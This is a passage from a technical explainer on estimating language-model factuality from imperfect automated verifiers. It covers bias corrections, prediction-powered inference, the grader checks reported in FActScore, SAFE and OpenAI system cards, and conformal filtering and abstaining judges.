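In practice, developers have only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that takes this into account. If the verifier has judged $n$ claims and people have labelled $m_1$ true claims and $m_0$ false ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}.$$

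The first term shrinks as the verifier judges more claims, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by the square of Youden's $J$, which is $Se + Sp - 1$, makes all three terms larger. For the example verifier, $J$ is 0.55, so the division multiplies the variance by 3.3.

With 100 labelled claims of each kind and unlimited verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the model with 20% false claims and 8 points for the model with 2%. An 8-point margin is too large to be of much use when the rate is 2%. The real uncertainty is larger for both models, because the formula treats claims as independent and claims from one biography tend to be wrong together.

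Labelling the right mixture of claims helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, followed by an allocation of roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1 - Sp}{1 - Se}}.$$

For the model with 2% false claims, this allocation splits 200 labels into about 31 for false claims and 169 for true ones, and the margin falls from 7.6 points to 5.9. Most of the labels go to true claims because nearly all the model's claims are true, so a small error in the sensitivity affects nearly all of them. For the model with 20% false claims, the margin barely falls, from 7.1 points to 6.9. A claim's label isn't known until someone checks it, so following the allocation also requires a stock of claims that people have already labelled.

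In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did except at a few values of the true rate. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They used GPT-4.1-mini to predict the votes and corrected its estimates of six models' win rates. The 95% intervals contained the win rate from the human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

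If people have to label claims anyway, they could label a random sample of the model's claims and count the false ones, without using a verifier. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected verifier beats this for the same number of labels. If the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, where half of the claims are true. For a model with 98% true claims, their condition requires both to be above about 0.98, so the verifier has to be about as accurate as the model it is checking. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

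### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data differently. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the verifier's pass rate on all the claims and adds the average difference between the human labels and the verifier's verdicts on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\pi = r_{\text{all}} + (\bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} - r_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Suppose the verifier passes 84% of all claims. On the labelled sample it passes 83%, and people mark 79% as true. Its pass rate there is four points too high, so the estimated share of all claims that are true is $84 - 4 = 80\%$.

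Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction because some of the sampling error cancels out. If the labelled sample includes too many false claims, the share that humans label true and the share that the verifier passes both fall, and the difference between them changes less. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples for any verifier that is better than chance but not perfect.

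A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{labelled}}).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. The best $\lambda$ depends on how informative the verdicts are, so a poor verifier does little harm. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that for pass/fail verdicts, no standard estimator does better in large samples than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$.

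Their formulas give the following 95% margins of error for the example verifier, in percentage points, with 400 randomly chosen labels and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | 20% of claims false | 2% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.9 | ±1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.2 | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 | ±2.3 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.1 | ±1.3 |

The last column is rough because so few of the 400 labelled claims are false. PPI++ is worth using for the less accurate model, where it reduces the variance by 36%, about as much as 225 extra labels would. For the more accurate model, it reduces the variance by only 10%, and both of the other corrections are worse than not using the verifier.

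Tests on real votes support the same conclusion. Chen, Lu and colleagues took 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons for each of three pairs of models, treated a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100, which made them almost uninformative. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. But the 41 to 49 human votes in the labelled sample would alone give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The judges were weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and adding their verdicts did not visibly improve on the human votes alone.

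Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference needs labels from the model under study. Suppose a developer labels claims from an old model, 80% of which are true, and uses them to assess a new model, 98% of whose claims are true. The verifier's pass rate was four points too high for the old model, so the method subtracts four points from the new model's pass rate of 93.9% and estimates that 10.1% of its claims are false. The real figure is 2%. The verifier's pass rate was about four points too low for the new model, so the method should have added four points. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common true claims are. In simulations by Lee and colleagues that changed only the share of true answers, it was the only one of five estimators to remain unbiased.

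### When the verifier's errors change

Reusing old labels is most attractive for comparing models. If the verifier has the same error rates on both, the corrected difference is simply

$$\pi_B - \pi_A = \frac{r_B - r_A}{J}.$$

With 100 labelled claims of each kind, the estimated difference between a model with 2% false claims and one with 20% is 18 points, plus or minus 3.4, using the example verifier. This estimate is much more precise than the estimate of either model's own rate, and adding a third model would require no new labels.

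This relies on the same assumption as the Bayes correction for a changed base rate, that the verifier behaves the same way on both models' true claims and on both models' false claims. When the new model is accurate, even a small change in sensitivity can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose 2% of the new model's claims are false. The developer measured a sensitivity of 0.95 on the old model, but the new model words its claims more clearly and the verifier passes 97% of the true ones. The formula then estimates that −1.6% of the claims are false. If sensitivity has instead fallen to 0.93, the estimate is 5.6%. If sensitivity stays at 0.95 but specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the estimate is 1.3%, a much smaller error because so few of the claims are false.

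*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison between two models much less accurate if the judge's error rates were measured on only one of them. Two language models answered exam questions, and a judge read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. In biology, Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

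Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction treated Gemma's extra failures as wrong answers, then enlarged the gap by dividing it by Qwen's $J$ of 0.38.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimates were almost uninformative. For Gemma, $J$ was 0.09, and the corrected interval for its accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. PPI++, using labels from both models, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true difference.

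PPI++ does not remove the need for new labels either. Fiedler shows that for PPI++ to give unbiased results for one model using labels from another, the weight $\lambda$ must equal $1/J$, which makes the formula identical to Rogan–Gladen.

Comparing $J$ between models can warn that a shared correction is unreliable, but it can't establish that the correction is safe. In mathematics the two models were almost tied, and the difference in $J$ could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore recommends that reports give sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with intervals for every model, state which model's labels they used, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor. This requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from reusing one model's labels.

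Even with a good verifier, the correction can also fail when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often the recommended item was missing from the catalogue. A language model decided whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and a person labelled 201 of the titles to check it. Only three of the labelled film titles were missing, so the specificity for films was estimated from three cases. The uncorrected share of missing films was between 0.6% and 2.7%, and the correction pushed the rates for three of the four models below zero. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. For toys, where missing titles were common, the correction was usable and changed the range from 49–61% to 44–65%.

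Unlike a negative rate, a verifier that passes everything gives no sign that something is wrong. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on an agent that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. If the check's specificity is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0/0, and assuming a higher value gives a defect rate of zero or less. The system's language model had often identified problems, but the pass/fail check did not use its findings. The correction therefore has to use the error rates of the verdict that produces the published number, which may differ from those of the underlying model.

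### FActScore and SAFE

The best-known factuality graders were compared with human checkers, but those comparisons did not measure what is needed to correct the graders' scores. For the *FActScore* study, Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model had written them. The automated version estimated a model's share of supported claims with an error below 2%. Min and colleagues then used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 other models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

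The 2% is an error in the total, so wrong passes and wrong failures can offset each other. The extent to which they do depends on the share of true claims. The example verifier overestimates that share by four points when it is 80% and underestimates it by four points when it is 98%. The human-labeled claims came from three models, whose claims were supported 42%, 58% and 71% of the time. A small error in that range is reasonable evidence about other models of 2023, but little evidence about a model that is right 98% of the time.

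SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), checks claims with Google searches. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims from the *FActScore* data. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims. Not all the disagreements were mistakes, because the annotators had checked the claims only against Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web.

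### OpenAI's factuality graders

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar check of a language-model grader. The grader, which had web access, extracted factual claims from answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use and marked the errors. People independently judged the extracted claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave them confidence in it.

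An agreement rate does not show how far off the grader's total is. Here are two invented sets of 100 claims, both with 75% agreement.

| Verdicts | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and people both mark the claim true | 67 | 67 |
| Both mark it false | 8 | 8 |
| Only the grader marks it false | 23 | 12 |
| Only the people mark it false | 2 | 13 |
| **False claims according to the grader** | **31** | **20** |
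| **False claims according to the people** | **10** | **21** |

In set B, the disagreements nearly cancel, so either the people's or the grader's count of false claims can be used. In set A, the share of false claims is 10% if the people are right in every disagreement and 31% if the grader is. A grader that passed every claim would find no errors, yet it would agree with the people on 90% of set A and 79% of set B, more than the real grader does on either set.

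Other measures of accuracy have the same problem. Ravikumar compared several ways of matching titles to a catalogue. Treating every title as present scored an F1 of 0.78, which beat a real matching rule at 0.76. The most common rule scored 0.86 but overstated the share of toys in the catalogue by 28 percentage points. Ravikumar therefore chose the matcher with the smallest error in that share. It made 24 mistakes on the 201 titles, but they partly cancelled, so its estimate was only four percentage points off.

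OpenAI's finding about the disagreements suggests a case closer to set A. If the grader is better than the people, the 25% disagreement rate overstates its error rate, and correcting it towards the human labels would make the result worse. A correction would need labels from people who had investigated each disagreement, and a count of how often each side was right. The card reports only which side was right more often. It also doesn't break down the 75% by model or by the label people gave, so readers can't calculate sensitivity or specificity. People saw only the claims the grader had extracted, so the check could not reveal errors in claims the grader had left out.

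These gaps affect the size of the improvements that OpenAI reports. The share of claims with errors was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. If the grader's error rates were the same for both models in each pair, the true percentage reductions were at least this large, because wrongly failing correct claims inflates the lower error rate proportionally more. If the reported rates were 20% for the old model and 7% for the new one, a 65% reduction, the example verifier's error rates would imply true rates of 27% and 4%, an 87% reduction.

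A better model might also change the grader's error rates, because its true claims may be easier to confirm and its remaining mistakes harder to spot. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of the new model's true claims instead of 5%, and caught 40% of its false ones instead of 60%, the new model's true error rate would be 15% and the reduction only 44%. The improvement would disappear only if the grader caught no more than about a quarter of the new model's false claims. That seems unlikely, so it is much more certain that the error rate fell than how far it fell.

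OpenAI also reports the share of whole responses with at least one major error, which was 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Failing true claims distorts this figure more than it distorts a claim-level error rate. If a grader fails 5% of true claims, each independently of the others, and counts any failed claim as an error in the response, it will flag 79% of accurate 30-claim responses. Counting only major errors should reduce the problem, but the 75% agreement on claims doesn't show by how much.

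For a second set of tests, on public prompts that included those from *FActScore*, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. It listed the claims in each response, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked them true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The card's section on hallucinations reports no human check of this grader, which was also grading its own answers. If o3 missed a larger share of its own errors than of gpt-5-thinking's, the real improvement was larger than reported. But if the two models make some of the same mistakes, o3 may have missed errors by both.

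OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second. The card's section on hallucinations does not describe the grader or give its sensitivity, specificity or agreement with people.

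The second measure is probably easier to grade reliably, because the grader can look for a particular error instead of searching for unknown ones. But the choice of conversations creates a bias even if the grader is perfect. The conversations are in the test because an earlier model got something wrong, so a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but different ones, would repeat fewer of the flagged errors. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as production rates. Correcting for the grader's mistakes would only give a more accurate error rate for the flagged conversations.

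## Using the score only to rank claims: conformal filtering

Conformal filtering deletes low-scoring claims so that a chosen share of responses, say 80%, contain no false claim. It is meant for a reader who has one biography and wants the false claims removed, since knowing that 4% of a model's claims are false doesn't help with that. The method only compares scores with one another, so they don't need to be calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it from conformal prediction, which can provide guarantees for the output of any predictive model, even one whose workings are unknown.

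### Setting the threshold

The developer collects $n$ responses and has people mark their claims true or false. For response $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score the verifier gave to any of its false claims, or 0 if it has none. Keeping only the claims that score above $r_i$ removes every false claim, and any lower threshold would leave at least one in.

The developer then sorts the values $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

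$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, the share of filtered responses that the user allows to contain a false claim. The brackets mean rounding up. The value at position $k$ is the threshold $q$. The filter keeps the claims in each new response that score above $q$.

In the biography of Ylona Garcia, the two unsupported claims scored 0.55 and 0.81, so its value is 0.81. Suppose it is one of nine labelled responses, with the values

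$$0,\; 0,\; 0.35,\; 0.50,\; 0.62,\; 0.70,\; 0.81,\; 0.88,\; 0.95.$$

The two zeros come from responses with no false claims. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the position is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$ and the threshold is 0.88. If a new response has claims scored 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, the filter keeps the first three.

Squaring every score would change the threshold to 0.774 and the scores to 0.941, 0.865, 0.810, 0.723 and 0.360, and the filter would keep the same three claims. Temperature scaling would make no difference either, since it also preserves the order of the scores.

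A developer who instead took the scores at face value and kept every claim scored above 0.80 would have left a false claim in three of the nine labelled responses. The conformal threshold leaves a false claim only in the last response.

With so few responses, the threshold is sensitive to how claims are labeled. The fact-checkers marked two other claims about Garcia as irrelevant, which scored 0.91 and 0.93. If the developer counted irrelevant claims as false, her biography's value would be 0.93, the threshold would rise to 0.93, and only one claim in the new response would be kept.

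Labellers can check each response's claims from the highest score down and stop at the first false one, because lower-scoring claims don't affect $r_i$. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a system must return enough items from a ranked list to include at least one acceptable item. It shows that the threshold is often determined before labellers have finished searching every list. Checking all the lists one rank at a time gave the same threshold as finishing each list before starting the next, with 15% to 82% fewer checks.

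### Why the guarantee holds

Let $r_{n+1}$ be the highest score of a false claim in the new response. Nobody knows this value, but the filtered response contains a false claim exactly when $r_{n+1} > q$. We therefore have to prove that $r_{n+1} \le q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

It assumes that the labelled responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If no two values are equal, the new value is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions when all the values are sorted together. It is at most $q$ exactly when it falls in one of the first $k$ positions, so

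$$P(\text{no false claim survives}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the probability, so the filter is only slightly stricter than necessary. Ties between values can only raise the probability.

The formula uses $n+1$ because the new response might have a higher value than all the labelled ones. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and the filter has to delete every claim. Nine labelled responses can therefore support a guarantee of at most 90%. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled responses, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

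The proof makes no assumption about how the verifier works or how its scores are distributed. It treats each response as a single unit, so it still holds when claims in the same response tend to be wrong together. That tendency made the error margins in the previous section too narrow.

The guarantee does require the developer to fix the scoring method before using the labelled responses to set the threshold. Suppose the developer trains a verifier on those responses until it has memorised them and scores every false claim in them 0. All nine values are then 0, so the threshold is 0 and the filter keeps every claim with a positive score. The guarantee fails because the verifier was trained on the labels for those responses but not for the new one, so the labelled and new responses are no longer exchangeable. Trying five scoring methods and choosing the one that deletes the fewest labelled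 claims is a milder form of the same mistake, as is choosing $\alpha$ after seeing how much text survives.

The usual remedy is to split the labelled data. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, used 1,421 medical questions to find the best weighted combination of four scores, and used other questions to set the threshold.

The 80% is an average over possible labelled samples as well as over new responses. A developer usually draws one sample and keeps the threshold it gives. If the nine responses are independent draws, about 44% of samples would give a threshold that leaves fewer than 80% of new responses free of false claims, and about 20% would leave fewer than 70%. Larger samples reduce this variation. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of prompts, and it can fail if the prompts or the model change.

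### What a bad score costs

The guarantee holds for any fixed scoring method, even a random number generator, but a bad score makes the filter delete more true claims. Suppose every response has 25 claims, five of them false, and scores are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The highest score among the five false claims is usually close to 1, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a large labelled sample, the threshold would be about $0.8^{1/5} = 0.956$. Only 4% of claims would survive, about one per response. A verifier that scored every true claim above every false one could keep all 20 true claims.

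If a verifier gives every claim the same score, the filter deletes every claim unless more than 80% of responses were already free of false claims. Above 80%, the threshold drops to 0 and the filter deletes nothing. This also happens with better verifiers, so the filter has no effect on a sufficiently accurate model's responses when the target is lenient.

AUROC can be a poor guide to how much text the filter will keep. Suppose that in every response, a verifier ranks four of the five false claims below all the true ones and the fifth above them. Its AUROC is a respectable 0.8, but the filter has to delete nearly everything to remove that fifth claim.

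The scores also have to be comparable between responses, since one threshold applies to all of them. Suppose a verifier gives true claims 0.95 and false claims 0.90 in one biography, but 0.30 and 0.20 in another. It separates true from false perfectly within each biography, but a threshold of 0.90 would delete the whole second one. Mohri and Hashimoto tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its own response, divided by the number of claims. The filter then removed a similar proportion of every response, but more claims overall.

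Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that relying on the highest-scoring false claim makes the threshold too sensitive to one bad score. Their filter multiplies the claims' scores together, starting from the highest, and stops before the product falls below a cut-off set on labelled data. For the new response in the example, the running products are 0.97, 0.90, 0.81, 0.69 and 0.41, so a cut-off of 0.80 would again keep three claims. In a response with 30 claims all scored 0.95, it would keep only four, whereas an ordinary threshold would keep all 30 or none. If the scores were calibrated and the errors independent, the product would be the probability that every claim kept so far is true.

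This rule uses the numerical values of the scores, so calibration can affect how much text is kept, but the guarantee still doesn't depend on calibration. On medical questions with an 80% target, Noh and colleagues kept 71% of claims, while the original filter kept 6%. Their system also combined three verifiers and set a separate threshold for each group of questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the product rule contributed.

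### Guarantees for claims and for responses

If a response contains ten claims, each with a calibrated score of 0.95, and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the errors never occur in the same response, the probability is 50%, and if they always occur together, it is 95%. The score of each claim is calibrated in all three cases, so calibration alone can't tell us which one holds. Conformal filtering counts whole responses, so it accounts for how errors cluster without modeling the clustering.

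A guarantee for responses can also sound weaker than it is. If each filtered response has ten claims, and 20% of the responses contain one false claim while the rest contain none, then 2% of the surviving claims are false. But the guarantee doesn't limit the number of false claims in a failed response, so every claim in that response could be false.

Empty responses count as successes. Suppose a filter with $\alpha = 0.2$ deletes every claim from half of the responses. A reader who sees only the nonempty responses could then find a false claim in 40% of them, and the guarantee would still hold because that is 20% of all responses.

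The guarantee applies to the list of surviving claims, and extends to the final text only if the model that writes it adds no new claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the list alongside the text so they can check one against the other.

### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The first asked for biographies of people from the *FActScore* study, the second (Natural Questions) consisted of real Google queries, and the third (MATH) consisted of mathematics problems, with each step of a solution counted as a claim. GPT-4 also split the responses into claims and wrote up the ones left after filtering.

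They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They accepted subjective claims and counted unverifiable claims as errors.

They compared five scoring rules. Two were baselines: random numbers, and the order in which the claims appeared, with earlier claims scoring higher. The third was GPT-4's own stated confidence. The fourth, frequency scoring, generated five more responses to the same prompt and counted how many supported the claim, using the stated confidence to break ties. The fifth used the true labels as scores, to show the best result any verifier could achieve.

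Frequency scoring did particularly well. The table gives its approximate results from 2024, for a model that is now far behind the best ones.

| Dataset | Responses with no false claim before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* biographies | 25% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | About a tenth |

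With 50 responses in each dataset, the percentages have margins of error of roughly 7 to 12 points. (The paper also gives the starting figure for biographies as 30%.)

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average share of responses without false claims closely followed the target. Across splits, the share had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 responses.

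At the 80% target, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it was not succeeding mainly by deleting whole responses. It did remove all the biographical content from some, including a biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, which became a statement that the model was uncertain and a suggestion to use a search engine.

In one MATH problem, GPT-4 had to evaluate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$. It correctly found that the first and last terms equal $i$, but it also gave $i$ for the middle term, which equals $-i$. The filter removed the incorrect step and left $i + i^{-25} + i$, a correct but unfinished solution.

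Steps in a proof often depend on earlier ones, but the filter can delete a step and keep a later one that relies on it, as with the TV programmes in Garcia's biography. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) develops a version for reasoning that accounts for these dependencies.

### Allowing some false claims

Other conformal methods define errors differently, and the same output can have very different error rates under each definition. Suppose a filter has processed five responses.

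| Response | Claims kept | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 0 |

Two of the five responses contain a false claim, so the error rate is 40% by the standard used so far. None contains more than three, so the error rate is 0% under a guarantee that allows up to three false claims per response. The average share of false claims per response is 12%, counting the empty response as 0%. Of the 30 surviving claims, 10% are false. Of the four responses that still have text, half contain a false claim.

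Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, because their scores separated true from false claims less well in biographies than in medical answers. The only change to the basic method is that $r_i$ becomes the fourth-highest score among a response's false claims. If a labelled response has false claims scored 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, $r_i$ drops from 0.95 to 0.20, so the threshold can be much lower.

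Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing that a minimum share of the claims left in a response are true, for example 70% for biographies. They found that this kept only a little more text.

### Limiting the average share of false claims

A user may care more about the average share of false claims than about how many responses have any. Conformal risk control extends the method to averages like this. Give each response a loss between 0 and 1, and choose the lowest threshold $t$ for which

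$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t)}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(t)$ is the loss of labelled response $i$ after filtering at $t$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the expected loss on a new response is then at most $\alpha$, provided that raising the threshold never increases any response's loss.

The original guarantee is the special case in which the loss is 1 if any false claim remains after filtering and 0 otherwise, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also shows. In the example with nine responses, the formula allows one failure, so the threshold is again 0.88.

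The share of false claims breaks the condition, because deleting a true claim increases the share among those left. For example, if a response has a false claim scored 0.97 and true claims scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.85, raising the threshold increases the share from 1/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and 1, then drops it to 0 when no claims are left. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when a loss can rise like this, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

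Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one restores the guarantee but can lose much of the benefit. In the response above, the replacement loss is 1 until the filter deletes the claim scored 0.97, so the method is as strict with this response as if no false claims were allowed.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) avoid the repair by starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it only as long as the average loss on the labelled sample stays within the limit. The guarantee then depends partly on stability: replacing one labelled response should have little effect on the result. On medical questions, they report tighter control of the share of false claims than existing methods, while keeping more true claims. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original guarantee also depends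 on a form of stability, which is automatic when the loss never rises with the threshold.

Empty responses can make these averages misleading too. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters answers about images, assigns an empty answer a loss of zero. A filter could then remove every claim from half of its responses, leave 20% false claims in each of the others, and still average 10%.

### Accepting or rejecting whole outputs

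In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) accept or reject whole outputs without editing them. They guarantee that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted outputs are unacceptable, and they leave the rejected ones for experts to check. They point out that deleting claims can make a response vague, which this method avoids. It also avoids the problem of empty responses, because the share is calculated only over accepted outputs.

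The method gives each new output $j$ a p-value,

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of unacceptable labelled outputs scoring at least as high as } j}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few bad outputs score as well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries across many tests, then sorts the p-values of the $m$ new outputs from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accepts the outputs up to that position.

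With ten new outputs and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12, and the others are above 0.3, the procedure accepts four outputs. Gui and colleagues applied the method to question answering and to radiology reports. A doctor could use the accepted reports and write the others from scratch.

### Prediction sets over verdicts

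A verifier can also return a set of possible verdicts that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For each labelled claim, the developer records how poorly the correct verdict fitted the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The developer then uses the same formula as before to pick a threshold from these values. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new claim contains every verdict with a probability of at least 0.15.

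Nechita (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 10,000 claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates claims on a six-level scale. When two small open models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets were small enough to be useful to a fact-checker. Without the article, sets with a 90% guarantee still met it, but they usually contained both true and false ratings, so a fact-checker couldn't use them to decide whether the claim was true. Since the article explains PolitiFact's rating, the better result mostly shows that the models could recognise a conclusion PolitiFact had already reached.

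*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible. An editor who should publish a claim only if its probability of being true is above 0.98 can't apply that rule to a set containing "true" and "mostly true".

The guarantee also covers only what the developer calibrated. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds one set of passages that support a claim and one of passages that refute it. The guarantee covers whether the sets include the relevant evidence, but not the verdict, which comes from comparing the two sets. The study therefore measures the verdict's accuracy separately.

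### Judges that abstain

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, guarantee that a language-model judge agrees with people at a chosen rate in the cases where it gives a verdict. Their judge picks the better of two texts, but the same procedure could apply to verdicts on claims.

The procedure starts by accepting only the judge's most confident verdicts on a labelled sample. It counts how often these disagree with the human choice and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. While the bound stays within the target, the procedure lowers the judge confidence required for acceptance and tests again. With a 10% target and a 90% confidence bound, 100 accepted verdicts would pass with at most five disagreements.

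The basic conformal filter meets its target on average over labelled samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample may miss it by a wide margin. Jung and colleagues' bound guarantees that at least 90% of labelled samples will produce a threshold that meets the target.

They tested this with 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 labelled comparisons each time. The targets were 90% agreement on summaries of Reddit posts and 85% on chatbot answers.

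| Method | Summaries: runs that met the target | Summaries: cases judged | Chatbot answers: runs that met the target | Chatbot answers: cases judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's confidence taken at face value | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set on labels without a confidence bound | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Jung and colleagues | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

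The method in the middle row is tuned to meet the target rate exactly on the labelled sample, so random variation makes it miss the target about half the time. The method in the last row adds the confidence bound and still judges about as many cases, partly because it has a better measure of confidence and uses a cascade of three models, from Mistral-7B up to GPT-4-turbo.

The model computes that confidence measure by imitating several human annotators, each from a few examples of their choices, and averaging the results. This cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE on the summaries from 0.196 to 0.039. The guarantee doesn't depend on this improvement, but a judge whose confidence better predicts human agreement can abstain on fewer cases.

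## How far scores are from true error rates

In recent measurements, the scores of most black-box verifiers are off by 10 to 30 percentage points on average, though a few are off by only about 5 on one benchmark. The gap for any given verifier changes with the subject, the prompt and the month of the test, so a developer can't look it up once and correct for it.

### Fourteen ways to score the same claims

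Bouchard and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 14 scorers on the same claims. Five models each answered 900 prompts, of which 500 asked for a biography and 400 for facts about a chemical element, a scientific law, a nerve or a mountain. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported by the subject's Wikipedia article. The comparison excluded subjective claims.

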